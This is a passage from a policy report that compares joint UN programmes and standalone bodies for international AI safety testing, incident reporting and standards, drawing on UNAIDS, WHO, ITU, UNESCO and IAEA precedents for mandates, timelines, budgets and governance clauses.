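The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, and neither a joint programme nor a new agency would obviously improve on it. Of the three cases, the UN's water report comes closest to an assessment written by a joint programme. Agencies led the chapters, and a small office had to repair late or weak drafts by authors it did not manage. The AI panel's members, by contrast, are responsible for the whole text themselves. The panel relies on what companies choose to publish, and an agency with its own testers would know more. But a separate testing body could pass its results to the panel, and the separation would leave the scientists free to criticise the tests.

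Setting standards for particular uses of AI suits a division of labour like the one at UNAIDS. WHO could lead on software that reads X-rays, and ITU on AI that manages telephone networks. The white paper recommends "sandboxes", supervised trials that would help countries develop common ways to assess AI risks. It also reports that more people adopt rules when those affected have helped to test them. Agencies with contacts in hospitals and schools are well placed to arrange such trials.

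The main worry is industry influence, since companies already drive much of ITU's work on standards. A new agency would need the same companies' engineers, so moving the work would not remove the problem. A joint programme could invite developers to comment on a standard but give them no vote on it. Setting safety limits for frontier models, such as how much help a model may give someone trying to make a weapon, is different because it requires seeing the results of the most dangerous tests. Most UN agencies should not hold that information.

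A joint programme has the most to offer in helping poorer states. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Coordination Questions* (1996) reports that there were 35 UN theme groups on HIV at the end of 1995. By mid-April 1996, three and a half months after UNAIDS opened, there were 90, covering 107 countries. Agencies could move this fast because their representatives already worked in those capitals and only had to start meeting. Specialists took longer to arrive, and only 13 of the 45 planned country advisers were in post by mid-April. WHO had lost its leadership of the UN's AIDS work, but its representatives chaired 78% of the theme groups, so it still led that work in most countries. In an AI programme, the agency with the most country offices might dominate in the same way.

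The record on money is less encouraging, since UNAIDS never raised anything close to what the Global Fund did. An AI programme could limit itself to advice and training, and leave a separate fund to pay for chips and other equipment. Part of each grant from that fund would then have to pay the agencies for their advice, because the Global Fund left UN agencies with a lot of unpaid work.

### Tasks that need access, secrecy or power

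A developer will want to know who is responsible for leaks before it hands over an unreleased model. Under the UNAIDS memorandum, the cosponsors accept no liability for anything the Executive Director or the staff do or fail to do. That was reasonable for a programme that gave advice about HIV, but a company would be unwise to lend a valuable model on those terms. A standalone body would probably have legal immunity too, but its founders could set up a compensation scheme and put one person in charge of security.

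A standalone body would still depend on others for access to models. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and works closely with the companies, but it is part of a government. The American and Chinese governments could forbid their companies to give the same access to a foreign body or a joint programme, which is a reason to start modestly with either form. National institutes could run the tests in their own laboratories while a few international staff watched and confirmed the results. A country without an institute would then have some assurance from people who do not work for the developer's government.

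Testing models in many languages doesn't require this secrecy. Anyone can try a released model in Wolof or Jamaican Creole, but writing good test questions requires people who speak the language and know what dangerous advice would sound like in it. UNESCO and the other agencies could find such people through universities and ministries, and the testing body could use their questions on unreleased models.

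Incident reports should go to one organisation, because at UNAIDS in 2018 several bodies could have dealt with the harassment complaints and each left them to the others. An existing agency could do the job if states had a legal duty to report to it. WHO's members must notify it within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The IAEA receives reports of nuclear accidents under a treaty that governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Governments have concealed outbreaks and accidents, and some would conceal AI incidents too. A deadline does not prevent this, but it makes it easier to show afterwards that a government broke the rule.

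ITU could host incident reporting, since it already deals with computer emergency teams, but its members include companies, and a developer might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to an organisation its competitors belong to. If states set up a testing body, its staff would be better able to judge how serious a report was, and they would already have secure premises.

The IAEA is the only one of the six bodies that carries out inspections with consequences. An ECOSOC resolution could not give a joint programme similar rights of entry. A full AI inspectorate set up today would be useless if the two leading countries exempted themselves, as the nuclear powers largely have from IAEA inspection. But the countries that did join would still need rules for their own data centres, and these would be hard to write during a crisis. States could negotiate the inspection rules now as a separate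 protocol and bring it into force once enough of the countries with large data centres had accepted it.

### How long a joint programme would take to change its mandate

Suppose ITU, UNESCO and WHO cosponsor an AI programme that advises on chatbots, and governments want it to cover AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a computer without supervision. After the programme's board approves the change, the three agencies still have to amend the agreement between them. If that agreement follows the UNAIDS memorandum, any one of them could block the amendment.

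Each agency has a supreme body of all its member states and a smaller council that meets more often.

| | ITU | UNESCO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme body | Plenipotentiary Conference, every four years | General Conference, every two years | World Health Assembly, every year |
| Smaller council | Council, once a year | Executive Board, at least four times in two years | Executive Board, twice a year |
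| Who approves a formal agreement with another agency | The Council, provisionally, until the Conference examines it | The Executive Board | The Assembly, by a two-thirds vote |
| Who can call an early meeting of the supreme body | Two thirds of the member states | The Executive Board, or a third of the member states | The Executive Board, or a majority of the member states |

The rules for ITU come from its constitution, and ITU confirms that its Council normally meets once a year. The rules for UNESCO come from its *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022).

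WHO's calendar largely determines the shortest wait. Its Executive Board prepares the Assembly's agenda early in the year, and in 2026 it met on 2–7 February and 25–26 May, according to WHO's *Executive Board*. A proposal ready for the February meeting could reach the Assembly in May. The change would take about four months if ITU's Council and UNESCO's board met in the same months and raised no objection. A proposal that arrived a day after the February meeting might have to wait for the Assembly in May 2027, about 15 months later. If any agency then altered the text, the others would have to approve it again, which could add another year.

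The wait is much longer if the new task falls outside an agency's constitution. ITU's purposes all concern telecommunications, so its members might decide that testing a model for knowledge about weapons needed a constitutional amendment, which only the Plenipotentiary Conference can adopt. UNESCO's amendments need six months' notice and a two-thirds vote of its General Conference. ITU's conference falls in even-numbered years and UNESCO's in odd-numbered ones, so if both agencies had to amend their constitutions at ordinary sessions, the fastest sequence would take about a year. If states just missed ITU's conference, they would wait almost four years. They could ask for an early conference, but about 130 governments would have to agree.

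| Change | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Within all three agencies' constitutions | About 4 months | About 15 months, or more than 2 years if an agency alters the text |
| Outside ITU's and UNESCO's constitutions | About 1 year | About 4 years, plus the time states take to accept the amendments |

That last delay can be very long. If an amendment changes UNESCO's basic aims or creates new obligations for its members, two thirds of member states must also accept it. In 1995 the General Conference adopted such an amendment, on how states leave the organisation. It was still not in force when UNESCO published the 2022 edition of its constitution.

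These figures leave out drafting, negotiation and any decision by ECOSOC. For comparison, the UNAIDS board took 13 months to answer the Secretary-General's proposal to close the programme, and ECOSOC still had to decide after that.

AI developers move much faster. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, or about one every 12 days, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that pace, it would release about 10 more models during the shortest wait of four months, 37 in 15 months and 119 in four years. Many would be variants of earlier models and raise no new safety problem, but one that did could be in use around the world well before the programme had permission to examine it.

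A broad mandate would avoid much of this delay. If the founding text covered "AI systems", with no list of types, the staff could add AI agents to their work without an amendment. The UNAIDS memorandum lets the board refer a matter to the cosponsors' committee to decide on its behalf. An AI programme could similarly let a technical committee change tests and guidance within days, subject to review at the board's next meeting. Some agencies would probably resist a broad mandate, since it would let the programme expand into their subjects.

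Standalone bodies need fewer steps to reach a decision, but they are not always quick. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's board took six years to approve the Additional Protocol. A single council can fairly easily change what its own staff do, but persuading states to accept new duties takes much longer.

### What a joint secretariat and a testing institute cost

The UNAIDS secretariat and Britain's AI Security Institute have similar budgets. Cullinan gives the secretariat's 2026 budget as $85.1 million. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound.

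| | UNAIDS secretariat, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $85.1 million | £66 million (about $86 million) |
| Staff | 294 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Main work | Coordination, data, campaigning and support for communities | Testing models and research on safety |
| Important resources outside the budget | The cosponsors' staff and offices | Priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion |

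A joint programme is not necessarily the cheaper option. It needs a secretariat, and its agencies also expect money. For 2024 and 2025, UNAIDS had an approved core budget of up to $210 million a year, with $146 million for the secretariat and $64 million for the cosponsors. The secretariat's share alone was about $60 million more than the cost of the British institute.

Salaries would be harder to compare, because AI engineers are expensive. UNAIDS spends 55% of its budget on staff, which works out at about $159,000 per person:

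$85.1 million × 0.55 ÷ 294 ≈ $159,000

If an AI safety body had to pay 100 testers twice that much, they would cost around $32 million a year, well over a third of a budget the size of UNAIDS's. A body that followed WHO's pay scales, as the UNAIDS secretariat does, might not be allowed to pay such salaries. A standalone body could set its own scales, though governments that pay their officials less might object.

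Computing power is the largest difference. The British institute has priority access to computers worth about 23 times its annual budget, which it shares with other researchers and does not have to buy. An international body would need either similar access from a host country or much more money. A host could withdraw that access after an unwelcome finding, so the body should have access in at least two countries.

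The comparison is rough, because most UNAIDS staff work in poorer countries and do a different job, and the British institute relies on its government for services that an international body would have to arrange for itself. It still suggests that rich governments could afford a small testing body, since they paid more than that for the UNAIDS secretariat as recently as 2025.

### Designs that mix the forms

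#### A joint programme and a small testing body

States could give the work that needs pooled expertise to a joint programme of existing UN agencies and set up a separate body for the rest. ITU, UNESCO, WHO and perhaps UNDP would run the programme, which would write standards for particular uses and help governments apply them. The separate body, with about 100 technical staff, would test frontier models, receive incident reports and recommend safety limits. It could start as a foundation, like the Global Fund, or be created by a treaty among willing states, like IRENA. A foundation would be quicker to set up, but governments may not trust it with secrets, and it could not gain inspection powers without a treaty.

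With two bodies, the founders would have to prevent a rivalry like the one between IRENA and the IEA. For example, the testing body might find that a model gives dangerous medical advice when users phrase their questions in a certain way, while WHO, acting for the joint programme, has told hospitals that the model is suitable. The founding texts should make the testing body responsible for reporting what a model can do and the programme responsible for advising on where to use it. They should also require each body to show the other its findings before publishing them, and limit the time for this review, perhaps to two weeks, so that neither can use it to delay a warning.

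The testing body's founding text would need rules on confidentiality. It should say who may see a model and how the body would compensate a developer for a leak. Staff should declare any shares in AI companies and wait a fixed period before joining a company whose models they have tested. Every member state should receive at least a summary of each result. Otherwise, poorer members would be paying for information that only rich members received.

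#### A joint programme with a date for conversion

Governments that want to start soon could found a joint programme and set a date, perhaps four years later, to decide whether to keep it, turn it into a standalone body or close it. This would give them experience of working together before they negotiated a treaty, and time to see whether the most serious risks had arrived.

An AI safety programme needs a more specific review clause than the one in the UNAIDS memorandum. That memorandum provided for one review, two years after it came into force, and has no clause on closing the programme, on a cosponsor leaving or on settling disputes. It therefore offered no procedure when the Secretary-General's plan for closure clashed with the board's timetable in 2025. The founding text of an AI safety programme should name the body that decides whether the programme continues, the majority it needs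 and the independent evaluators who report to it first. It should also require the same majority to close the programme before the review.

The text would also have to cover what happens if governments fail to agree. If the programme then closed automatically, a hostile state could end it by blocking a decision. If it continued automatically, the agencies could avoid conversion by dragging out the talks, and they would have good reason to, since a new body would take over some of their work and money. As a compromise, the programme could continue for one year with the same budget, after which governments would decide on conversion by simple majority. The agencies' governing bodies would have to accept this procedure at the start, because they would have much less reason to do so later.

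Conversion also needs money. Devex's *Board agrees for UNAIDS to use its reserves for restructuring* puts the cost of restructuring the UNAIDS secretariat at $32.8 million over 2025 and 2026. The board allowed the Executive Director to use up to $15 million of UNAIDS's $35 million reserve. Without that money, the programme could have been $8.7 million short in 2026. A new programme would start with no reserve, so its founders should require it to build one from a fixed share of each contribution.

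#### National institutes with a UN office

The quickest design to set up would add only a UN office, with perhaps 20 staff, to the joint model testing that national institutes already do. The office would publish the institutes' methods, pass on summaries of their results and arrange training. This design would need no treaty, and the institutes could keep their secrets. But the office would mainly coordinate, and UN-Energy shows how little a coordinating body can do without money or committed members. The founding text should at least guarantee the office's funding for several years and require the institutes to share a summary of each joint test within a fixed time. An institute that refused even this duty would probably share little voluntarily.

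### Clauses against the faults at UNAIDS

Some faults that evaluators found at UNAIDS could appear in any of these designs. Many of them are easier to address in a founding text than through later reform, because no director or agency has a position to defend when the body is founded.

| Fault or gap at UNAIDS | Clause for an AI safety body | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cosponsors could decline what the board asked | Each agency's governing body accepts a list of duties before the agency joins | Joint programme |
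| A lead agency might have no staff in a country | If it cannot do the work within six months, the task and its money pass to another agency | Joint programme |
| Agencies kept their status whatever they contributed | The board checks each agency's contribution with every budget and can suspend its funding | Joint programme |
| The agencies chose the candidate for Executive Director and the board had no way to judge performance | The board appoints, reviews and can dismiss the director, and can meet without the director present | All designs |
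| Complaints and audit findings reached the board through management | An inspector general and an outside oversight committee report directly to the board | All designs |
| A few donors supplied most of the money | Dues for basic costs, and a limit on any one state's share | All designs |
| The programme could not show its own effect | Yearly figures on faults found, faults fixed and the time developers took | Testing body |

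Two of the Joint Inspection Unit's suggestions would also make good clauses. According to UNAIDS, the inspectors wanted the board and the Executive Director to agree with the auditors on how much auditing the programme needed. They also wanted the board to receive a table showing which of their recommendations the programme had accepted and carried out. In a testing body, a similar table could list the safety faults that developers had promised to fix. It might have to stay confidential until the faults were fixed, since publishing an unfixed fault could help an attacker.

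A limit on one state's share would be the hardest of these clauses to agree on. It protects the body from a donor that wants to suppress a finding, but it requires others to pay more. If no state could pay over 15% of an $86 million budget, the largest contribution would be about $13 million, and at least six other states would have to cover the remaining $73 million. Middle-sized countries such as Canada, South Korea or Brazil may be able to afford a share, especially if their own institutes can use the results.
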